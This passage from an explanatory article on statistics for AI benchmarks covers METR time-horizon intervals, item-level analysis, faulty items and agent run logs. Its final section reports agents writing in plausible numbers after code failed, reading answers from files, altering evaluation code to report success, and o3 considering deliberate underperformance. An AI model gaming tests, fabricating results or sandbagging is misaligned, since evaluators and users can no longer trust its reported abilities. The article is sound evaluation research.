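5. Repeat all this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $h$.

Drawing families first accounts for the similarity of tasks within a family. On average, a resample leaves out about 37% of the families. If it misses several hard families of multi-hour tasks, the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon longer. Like an interval for generalized accuracy, this interval therefore describes how much the horizon might change with another set of families of the same kind.

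Redrawing the attempts adds little width to the confidence intervals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. If success rates in the mixed third were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the intraclass correlation would be 0.78, close to the 0.74 in Table A. With eight attempts per task, run noise would then make up less than 4% of the variance between task averages. METR has since reduced the number of attempts to six, which should barely reduce precision.

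### Why the intervals span a factor of two

The first four rows of the table are METR's estimates from January 2026, before a correction described below. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which was written after the correction.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
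| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

Much of the interval's width comes from the shallow slope. Near the horizon, doubling a task's length lowers the chance of success by only 15 points, so if tasks of about that length happen to be 15 points easier than is typical, the estimated horizon doubles. Estimating a pass rate near 50% to within 15 points takes about 45 unrelated tasks, assuming the model always passes or always fails each one. The fit also uses shorter and longer tasks, but METR's 228 tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and many are related. Such a suite can estimate the horizon to within about a factor of two in each direction.

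The upper end of the interval is much less certain for the strongest models, because they fail few of the tasks in the suite. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, even after METR raised the number from 14 in January 2026. That increase cut the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 then passed so many of the long tasks that the upper end of its interval was 5.5 times its estimate. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein warned readers to take the description "extremely noisy" literally.

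### A mistake repeated in every resample

The bootstrap measures only sampling error, which comes from chance in which tasks and attempts were sampled. Modelling error comes from assumptions in the analysis, such as the shape of the curve or the human time assigned to a task. Every resample uses the same assumptions, so an error in them shifts all 10,000 results together.

METR found an example in its own code. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR's Alexander Barry explains that the fitting procedure had included regularization, a penalty on steep slopes. The code maximised ten times the log-likelihood minus $\beta^2$, which made every curve slightly too flat.

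A flatter curve lengthens a strong model's horizon because most of the tasks are shorter than that horizon. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks. The curve through that point falls to 50% at 5.0 hours if its slope is 0.6, and at 6.8 hours if its slope is 0.5. When METR effectively removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to shorten weak models' 50% horizons and almost all models' 80% horizons.

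A 20% error is small compared with an interval that spans a factor of two in each direction. But it favoured strong models over weak ones, so it also made progress look slightly faster than it was, and readers could not have detected it from the published intervals.

### Other choices that shift the estimate

Barry also tested choices that are defensible but not obviously right. Most of the tests focus on Claude Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive to the assumptions because it had the longest horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes.

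| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Correcting for noise in human times | About 30% lower for the strongest models, possibly 0 to 60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0 to 50% |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models | Small |
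| Using only private tasks | Usually within 5 to 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Larger changes, lower for most recent models |

METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as one where it predicted 50%, so a few failures on very short tasks can flatten the whole curve. To show this, Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The change made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

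METR treats each task's human time as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. METR relies on such guesses for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest recorded times probably include many overestimates, which lengthen the strongest models' horizons.

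Nobody can remove this noise from the data, so Barry used a method called SIMEX to estimate what the horizon would be without it. SIMEX adds more noise to the human times, refits the curve, records how the horizon changes with the amount of noise, and extends that trend back to zero noise. It gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. This estimate is very uncertain, because when Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150%.

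**Public tasks.** METR has published the text and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. If so, the drop is mostly sampling error, which the bootstrap does cover.

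Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates inside the published intervals. Most single changes do, but their effects can add up. Together, dropping the public tasks and correcting for noise in the human times lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the lower end of its interval. An interval that covered both sampling error and these choices would have to extend lower.

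Some of the adjustments would raise the time horizons. METR's Thomas Kwa, in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026), notes that METR leaves out people's failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours would lengthen the human times. Replacing the geometric mean of several people's times with the ordinary average, which is about 25% higher, would also lengthen them.

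The bootstrap also assumes that a repetition would draw tasks from the same population. METR's January 2026 revision of the suite added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, and METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The 57% fall took one of them below its old 95% interval, even though the old and new suites share most of their tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

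### Comparing models with overlapping intervals

Critics have complained that the intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ in ability. METR replies that models share much of the error, so differences between them are often significant even when their intervals overlap. Kwa and colleagues explain that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and that if the sampled tasks happen to be easy, every model's estimated horizon is longer.

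Whether GPT-5's horizon is significantly longer than o3's depends on how much of this error the two estimates share. GPT-5's published horizon is 1.8 times as long as o3's. If the errors were independent, the ratio would have to be 2.4 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, a ratio of 1.7 would be enough. The observed ratio becomes significant at a correlation of about 0.6. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.73 between models' results across tasks, but some of that reflects the length of the tasks, which the curve already accounts for. A paired bootstrap over families and tasks would settle the question for any two models, and could be done with the public data.

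When METR changed its evaluation software, GPT-4o's measured time horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.1) to 6.0 (2.8 to 12.4). The intervals overlap over most of their length, but when METR compared the two sets of scores task by task, GPT-4o did significantly better in the old system.

METR's defence is therefore right in principle, but it doesn't justify close comparisons. Kwa describes the error bars for differences between models as only "a bit smaller", and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Shared error affects the trend much less, because the doubling time stays the same if every horizon is too long by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days.

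### What outsiders found in the data

METR's public files have a row for each attempt, listing the model, the task and its family, the result, how long the task takes a human, and whether that time was measured or estimated. This is the second of the four levels of publication described earlier, and it gives readers enough data to refit every curve and recompute every interval.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used METR's data to fit a statistical model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Steady exponential growth and several other growth patterns fitted the results about equally well but gave different forecasts. The average predicted date for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with exponential growth and November 2027 with one form of accelerating growth.

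Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR ignores differences in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already reflects those differences because it is fitted to all the tasks of a given length, easy and hard. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figures describe only a task of average difficulty, but did not withdraw the lower estimates.

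Barry had built a similar statistical model, but its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were a tenth as long. Barry's explanation is that Moss treated errors in the guessed human times as real differences in difficulty, while Barry used only tasks with measured times. Moss had only the average time for each task, not the individual times, and so couldn't separate these errors from real differences. The 80% horizons are therefore much less certain than the 50% horizons, which don't depend on differences in difficulty in Moss's model.

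Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data, requiring only that longer tasks are never easier on average. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. So going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

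Their version predicted results on held-out task families better than a version of METR's curve with one slope for all models, on all 12 measures they used. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. It made almost no difference for the strongest models.

They also counted how often a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result. If success depended only on the model's ability and how long the task takes humans, this would happen in about 60% of the sets of attempts. It happened in 83%, so tasks of the same length must differ greatly in difficulty. METR's bootstrap allows for this because it resamples whole tasks and task families.

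In the latest re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human task times through to the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, roughly the size of Barry's noise correction but in the opposite direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

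Outsiders evidently have some data on individual human attempts. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human results to compare the reliability of people and models on tasks of increasing length. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. Assigning tasks that way would make long tasks look shorter than they are and, unlike random noise in the human times, could change the doubling time.

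### The suite in late 2026

METR's February 2026 progress report described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed almost everything in it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published no further estimates from that suite.

METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks with much longer estimated human times and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now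 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Longer tasks address the largest source of sampling error for the strongest models, but they make the modelling assumptions harder to check. Few people will spend a week on a timed test, so more of the human times have to be guessed. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may change beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in a model could double its measured horizon, and the bootstrap interval would not reflect this.

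## What question-by-question results show that averages hide

Outsiders could refit METR's curves because METR publishes the result of every attempt. For an ordinary benchmark, the equivalent data is a grid of ones and zeros, and averaging discards most of the information. Table B shows the full grid for the other invented model from the first section, which also scores 60%.

**Table B**

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Attempts passed |
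|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Score | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 24 of 40 = 60% |

The four runs in Table B have the same scores as those in Table A, so even a reader who saw every run's score couldn't tell the two models apart. Only the pass@4 and pass^4 scores given earlier distinguish them. The model in Table A passes 70% of items at least once and 50% every time, while the model in Table B passes every item at least once but none every time.

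Resampling the items gives a standard error of 3.9 points for Table B, compared with 13.8 for Table A, because Table B's items are all about equally hard for the model. The 3.9 is low partly by chance, since the item averages are more alike than they would usually be with four attempts each. If every item really had a 60% chance of success, the correct standard error would be 7.7 points, which is the pooled figure that was wrong for Table A.

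### When a six-point lead means something

Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 items once, and one passes 70 while the other passes 64. The paired formula requires the difference between their scores on each item, but the averages show only that these differences add up to 6.

| How the results line up | Items on which the models disagree | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
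| The weaker model passes only items that the stronger one also passes | 6 | 1 to 11 |
| The two models' successes are unrelated | about 44 | −7 to 19 |
| The models' failures do not overlap | 66 | −10 to 22 |

In the top row, the stronger model wins six items and loses none, so the gap has a standard error of 2.4 points. In the bottom row, it wins 36 and loses 30, so the standard error is 8.1 points. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell which row applies, so they don't know whether another set of items could easily reverse the lead.

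Even the result in the top row depends on very few items. The Bonett–Price interval, which is safer with so few disagreements, still excludes zero if the weaker model passes none of the items that the stronger one fails. If the weaker model passes just one of those items and the scores stay at 70 and 64, the interval includes zero.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of nested results. It tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a specialist about a day or less. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, and no agent solved the one it missed, so Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, so the gap is again six points, but it comes from only three problems, and the paired interval runs from about −1 to 13. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and the interval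 for its gap to Astra, 17 to 43 points, is far from zero.

Results are usually more mixed. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, includes a table of results for 29 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 92% on them and DeepSeek v4 Pro averages 85%. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on nine tasks, DeepSeek did better on four, and they tied on the other 16. From that table, a reader can calculate a paired interval of about −1 to 15 points for the gap between the averages. Treating the two averages as independent would give a wider interval of −3 to 17 points.

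The grid also helps explain differences between two tests of the same model. In the experiment by Chandra and colleagues, GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it. Most of the difference came from a set of linked problems about the electronic structure of materials. With web access, the agent made a sign error early in its analysis and carried it through the set, so it got several problems wrong. Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems both with and without web access, but some of the problems it solved were different in each case.

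Averages can even put systems in a questionable order when the scores are not pass/fail. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) ranked language systems on each test instance and added up the ranks instead of averaging the scores. They reached different conclusions about which systems were best, partly because a measure with a large numerical range can dominate an average. This problem doesn't arise with pass/fail items if tied systems share a rank, because the number of items on which one system beats another, minus the number on which it loses, then equals the difference between their totals.

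### Finding faulty items

Item-level results from many models can also help identify faulty items. Evaluators who publish only an average are in effect assuming that it captures everything the scores can reveal about a model's ability. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that if the average does capture everything, the scores must follow the simplest mixed model described earlier, in which a stronger model is more likely than a weaker one to pass any given item. Across models, an item's score should then rise with the total score, and no two items should be negatively correlated. An item that breaks this pattern may be faulty, but readers can't find it from the average alone.

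Truong and colleagues built three warning signs from these correlations and tested them on 997 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Human reviewers had already marked 88 of the questions as invalid. The signs found invalid questions faster than a simpler method based on disagreement between models, although each sign missed some. They then applied the method to nine benchmarks and had experts inspect the flagged questions. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws.

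A small share of invalid questions can greatly change a model's rank. Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, and that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second after revision. This is probably because strong models answer nearly all the valid questions correctly, so the invalid ones determine their order.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies similar methods to OpenEval, the public collection that supplied some of the real data in the evalstats tests. OpenEval has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, with between 11 and 252 models per dataset. Each record can include the original item, the input the model actually received, the model's settings, its response and the score.

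The OpenEval researchers calculated two numbers for each item. Difficulty is the average score across models, so a higher value means an easier item. Discrimination is the correlation, across models, between the score on that item and the total score on the others. One MMLU item had a discrimination of 0.84, so models that did well on the other items usually passed it. Two others had values near or below zero, and some of the strongest models did worse on them than weaker models did.

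They analysed 567 MMLU items with 66 models from before November 2023, and 1,000 MMLU-Pro items with 72 models from after June 2024.

| Average score on the item | MMLU items | Their mean discrimination | MMLU-Pro items | Their mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20% to 40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40% to 60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60% to 80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
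| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The other 22 MMLU-Pro items have no discrimination value because all the models got the same result on them.

The top row is the most worrying. On a quarter of the MMLU items, the models averaged below 20%, although guessing among four options would give 25%. Stronger models were no more likely than weaker ones to choose the official answer, so those items were almost useless for judging which of these models was better. More than a third of the MMLU-Pro items are now easy for most models, even though its designers made it harder than MMLU.

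MMLU-Pro separates models better than MMLU at every level of difficulty, as its designers intended. However, the two benchmarks were tested on different groups of models, which may explain part of the advantage.

The OpenEval researchers checked whether the results depended on the choice of models by expanding the MMLU-Pro group to 122 models and redrawing samples of 72 from it. The resampled discrimination values had an average correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. Leaving out any one developer's models also made little difference. But the 90% interval for a single item's discrimination was about 0.23 wide on average, so a value slightly below zero is only weak evidence that an item is flawed. Low discrimination can result from a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording, but also from a sound question about a skill that few other items test.

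*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, went further by sending suspicious questions to experts. After testing 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions, its developers selected the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. Based on the experts' review, they removed two questions, sent 19 for revision, and excluded all 21 from scoring. They then used the saved responses to recalculate every model's accuracy on the remaining 359 questions. The review covered only the extremes, so it can't show how many of the other 340 questions have similar problems.

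Reading individual items can reveal grading errors without any statistics. Chandra and colleagues at first marked more of Astra's physics answers wrong than they did in the final grading. They consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, and this revealed subtle errors in several reference solutions. Astra's answers matched all of the corrected solutions. Each such correction adds two percentage points to the score on a 50-item benchmark. An automated analysis also found two problems that did not specify a mathematical convention, so the researchers changed the grading key to accept the conventions the agents had used.

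Having experts recheck the answers a model got marked wrong tends to raise that model's score. The experts will find faulty reference solutions that disagree with a strong model's answers, but not those that contain the same mistake as the model's answer. To avoid this bias, they would also have to check a random sample of the answers marked right.

### Items that test the wrong thing

A benchmark question can have a correct answer key and still measure the wrong skill. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) calls this construct misalignment and gives irrelevant knowledge, formatting quirks and accidental cues as examples.

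The OpenEval researchers found a likely case in bAbI Task 15, a test of basic deduction. One item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, gives similar facts about other animals, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers used factor analysis to describe each item by a few numbers, called loadings, based on which models pass it, then grouped items with similar loadings into three clusters.

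The clusters matched the answers almost perfectly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster, and 326 of the 332 "wolf" items into another. The third contained all 225 "mouse" items and 221 of the 224 "cat" items. If the models differed only in their ability to deduce, the animal in the answer shouldn't matter. The researchers conclude that the scores partly reflect each model's tendency to pick certain animals, perhaps because wolves are an obvious thing to fear. Some models may still deduce the answers correctly, since the analysis explains only the differences between models.

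Factor analysis can also support a benchmark's claims. For MMLU-Pro, the researchers kept four factors and had GPT-5 suggest what the 100 items most strongly tied to each one had in common, then revised the labels by hand:

- formal, quantitative modelling in several steps
- recall within a subject, with simple reasoning
- conceptual understanding and explanation
- applied judgement about cases

These are closer to kinds of reasoning than to school subjects, which fits the designers' aim of testing reasoning more than MMLU does. Items from the same subject, such as physics, could have very different loadings, so averages by subject would not show this structure.

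To check the labels, the researchers compared models' scores on each group of 100 items with their scores on GPQA and on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The results broadly matched the labels. For example, scores on the recall and conceptual understanding groups were less closely related to scores on the two outside tests. The researchers call the labels exploratory, which is reasonable because another language model proposed them.

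### Ranking agents with fewer tasks

Publishing task-by-task results can also make later evaluations cheaper. Evaluating agents on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) cost about $40,000, with only one run of each configuration. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used the task-by-task results from seven of those benchmarks and from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to test whether fewer tasks would produce the same ranking. The data covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga notes that the study was possible only because HAL and Terminal-Bench publish every agent's result on every task.

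The proposed rule keeps only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% in earlier attempts. Tasks that every agent solves, or that none can, don't help distinguish between agents. In the logistic model that Ndzomga uses, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the task's pass rate, so it is highest at 50%.

To test the rule fairly, Ndzomga chose the tasks using some agents' results and then used those tasks to rank other agents. The rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the ranking from 39 of the 89 tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from all 89. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, using 95 of the 300 tasks gave a correlation of about 0.92 and would save a median of $189 per run. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four tasks in the 30–70% range, too few for the rule to work.

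Predicting an agent's full score from the smaller set was harder. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, but only 65% when the agents used a scaffold absent from the earlier data. Even then, the predictions put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Ndzomga therefore recommends using the smaller set to report only rankings, and occasionally running the full benchmark to check that the selected tasks are still suitable.

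The rankings may be less reliable than these figures suggest. Each smaller set is part of the full benchmark, and the same attempts count in both, so lucky passes make the two rankings agree more closely. The pairs of agents in the wrong order probably have similar scores, and those are the pairs readers most need help comparing. The 30–70% rule also doesn't always do better than random selection. On Terminal-Bench, which has by far the most agents, random sets of the same size did equally well on average. The rule helped more on small benchmarks such as CoreBench Hard, where the average correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.78 for random sets.

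Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish one plain table with a row for each agent-task pair, listing the result, scaffold, model and date. Evaluators already have these data when they compute the average, though they may have reasons not to release them. Many nominally public results are scattered across nested files, so other researchers have to reassemble them.

### Re-analysing a published claim

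The debate over *GSM-Symbolic* shows how much missing question-by-question results can limit outside checks. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. They concluded that language models do not reason formally, and the paper received wide attention.

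*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested that decline statistically. The available data were each model's score on the 100 original questions and its average on the new versions, with no results for individual questions. The post used Fisher's exact test, which treats the answers to the original questions and the new versions as unrelated. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no statistically significant difference.

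The authors found weak evidence of a general decline when they considered the models together. They used one model from each of seven families because related models tend to have similar results. The decline was just significant with the largest model from each family (*p* = 0.047) and not quite significant with the smallest (*p* = 0.078).

The 21 non-significant results are weak evidence that the models were unaffected. If a model scores 80% on 100 original questions, the 95% interval extends about 8 points either side, so a real drop of 5 points would usually go undetected. Comparing each original question with its own 50 versions would remove much of that uncertainty, because they share a template and so tend to be similarly hard. The post acknowledges that its analysis lacked the question-level results needed for this comparison.

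In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models to get question-by-question results. They fitted a mixed model that gave each template its own difficulty, and repeated the fit on 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the templates. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, before any correction for testing 20 models. The averages had shown only four such changes among 25 models. The item-level results therefore strengthened part of the original finding, although the other 12 models showed no significant change.

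Larger numbers in the questions may also help explain the decline. The ICLR post examined a template about a child's toys that was printed in the original paper. The original question had a total of 62 toys, but the template drew totals from 100 to 500, so it could never reproduce the original. Larger numbers make arithmetic mistakes more likely. For Phi-3.5-mini, the post estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower the chance of doing all the sums correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%, a drop of 4.5 points, which is close to the model's overall decline of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated effect was less than one point.

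Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers are systematically larger across the whole set of new questions. Adjusting for this accounted for half of the remaining significant results. They also tried four other prompt formats, and for five of the eight affected models, the change was no longer significant with any of these formats. These results show that the decline has several causes and doesn't affect every model, though they don't prove that the models reason well.

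### What item-level scores cannot reveal

A grid of scores shows which attempts failed, but not why. In the physics benchmark, Opus 5.5 failed one problem because it repeatedly reached its limit on output length. DeepSeek ran out of time on another. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. Each of these failures scores zero, just as an algebra mistake would. Longer limits might fix the first two, but probably not the others.

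Scores are also not enough to correct a grading error. Anyone with the grid can drop a faulty question and recalculate the average, but changing the answer key or accepting answers that follow a second convention requires the model's answers. Truong and colleagues point out that grading mistakes take more work to find than faulty questions, because reviewers have to read the models' outputs as well as the questions and answer keys.

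Correlations can't help diagnose an item that every model passes or every model fails, because its scores don't vary. The physics problem that all five agents failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and a reader could learn only from the problem's text that its solution relied on a play on the terms in the question.

Even when scores vary, the diagnosis of an item depends on which models were tested. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) collects 20 responses from each model to each item before flagging any items for review, and still treats its conclusions as specific to the chosen models. Adding more models may not help much, because many share training data or are derived from one another and may therefore make the same mistakes.

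A pass can be as ambiguous as a failure, because the agent may have worked out the answer, remembered it from training data or found a way around the task. In the physics benchmark, some agents without web access solved problems that depend on formulas or notation from papers they could not open. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models had memorised much of the research literature. The problems were unpublished, so the agents still had to adapt what they remembered, but a 1 in the results grid records only a pass, not how much of the work was recall.

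## What reading full run logs has shown

Researchers who read the full run logs of well-known benchmarks found passes the agents had not earned and failures that were the evaluators' fault. On one benchmark, correcting such failures raised an agent's score by 17 percentage points.

### What a log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, the scaffold's tools and prompts, and any standing instructions from the model's provider. Execution is a loop in which the model reasons, takes an action such as running a command, and reads the result. It can last a few steps or thousands. The outputs are the final answer, the reason the attempt ended, and the grader's rules and verdict.

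The inputs to a benchmark run come from several organisations and can conflict. Agents taking AssistantBench, a test of web research, are supposed to return a blank if they can't find an answer, but the scaffold instructions in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

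Kirgis and colleagues group the problems they found in logs into three kinds:

- **Internal validity.** The score misstates how well the agent can do the benchmark's own tasks, because it took a shortcut or because something blocked it.
- **External validity.** The score is accurate but doesn't carry over to real use. In a METR study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the automated tests.
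- **Safety.** A good score conceals harmful or worrying behaviour. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 considered underperforming on purpose, then answered honestly. Its score was the same as if it had never considered it.

A confidence interval can't reveal any of these problems because its calculation assumes every mark is correct. Item-level results can at most show which marks look odd.

### Passes the agent had not earned

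HAL covers 21,730 attempts at nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, by agents built on nine models. Kapoor and colleagues searched 2,184 of the logs, from four benchmarks, for shortcuts and other behaviour. On AssistantBench they found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answer online, in the published dataset or in a paper. In two of the three cases they describe in detail, the agent carried on without using the answer.

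A more serious problem was in the official agent supplied with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The agent's prompt includes worked examples, and Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 running it on the airline tasks when the log search revealed that some of those examples were tasks from the test itself. They discarded every result from that agent. They could not have found the problem from the scores alone, because an agent that has seen some of the answers looks like a better agent.

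Shortcuts are also common on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to rerun the code of 45 published papers and report specific results. Some agents searched the code for a label instead of producing the figure, and others wrote in plausible numbers after the code failed to run. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file, and 15 errors in the tasks or their grading. They fixed or removed the affected tasks and added ten new ones, bringing the total to 39.

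The leading agents still did very well. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, scored 95% on the original tasks after regrading and 90% on the new version (Wilson interval 76% to 96%). So the shortcuts probably explain little of that agent's success, though nobody could have known that before removing them.

Kirgis and colleagues list other documented cases. Coding agents have found the fix they were supposed to write in a later version of the same project, and some have altered the evaluation code so that it reported success.

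### Failures that were not the agent's fault

The 17-point correction came from overly strict grading on CORE-Bench Hard, which HAL's team describes in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, but it scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code. Carlini also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers.

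The benchmark's designers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any number inside a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next result. For three results with average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the textbook interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\, s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}$$

If all three runs give the same number, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value, just as a bootstrap interval does when every item has the same score. The grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other tasks were worded vaguely, and the grader accepted only one of the reasonable readings. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth because a dataset it needed had disappeared from the web. The score rose from 78% to 95%.

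A score of 78% on 45 tasks means 35 passes, with a Wilson interval of 64% to 87%. The corrected score lies outside that interval, even though the interval is meant to allow for a different sample of tasks. The grading errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, so the grader had few correct answers to reject.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug in its HCAST software tasks led METR to underestimate the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. An error of that size in a time horizon would not show within an interval that spans a factor of two in each direction. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it usually changed or removed tasks because they had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on.

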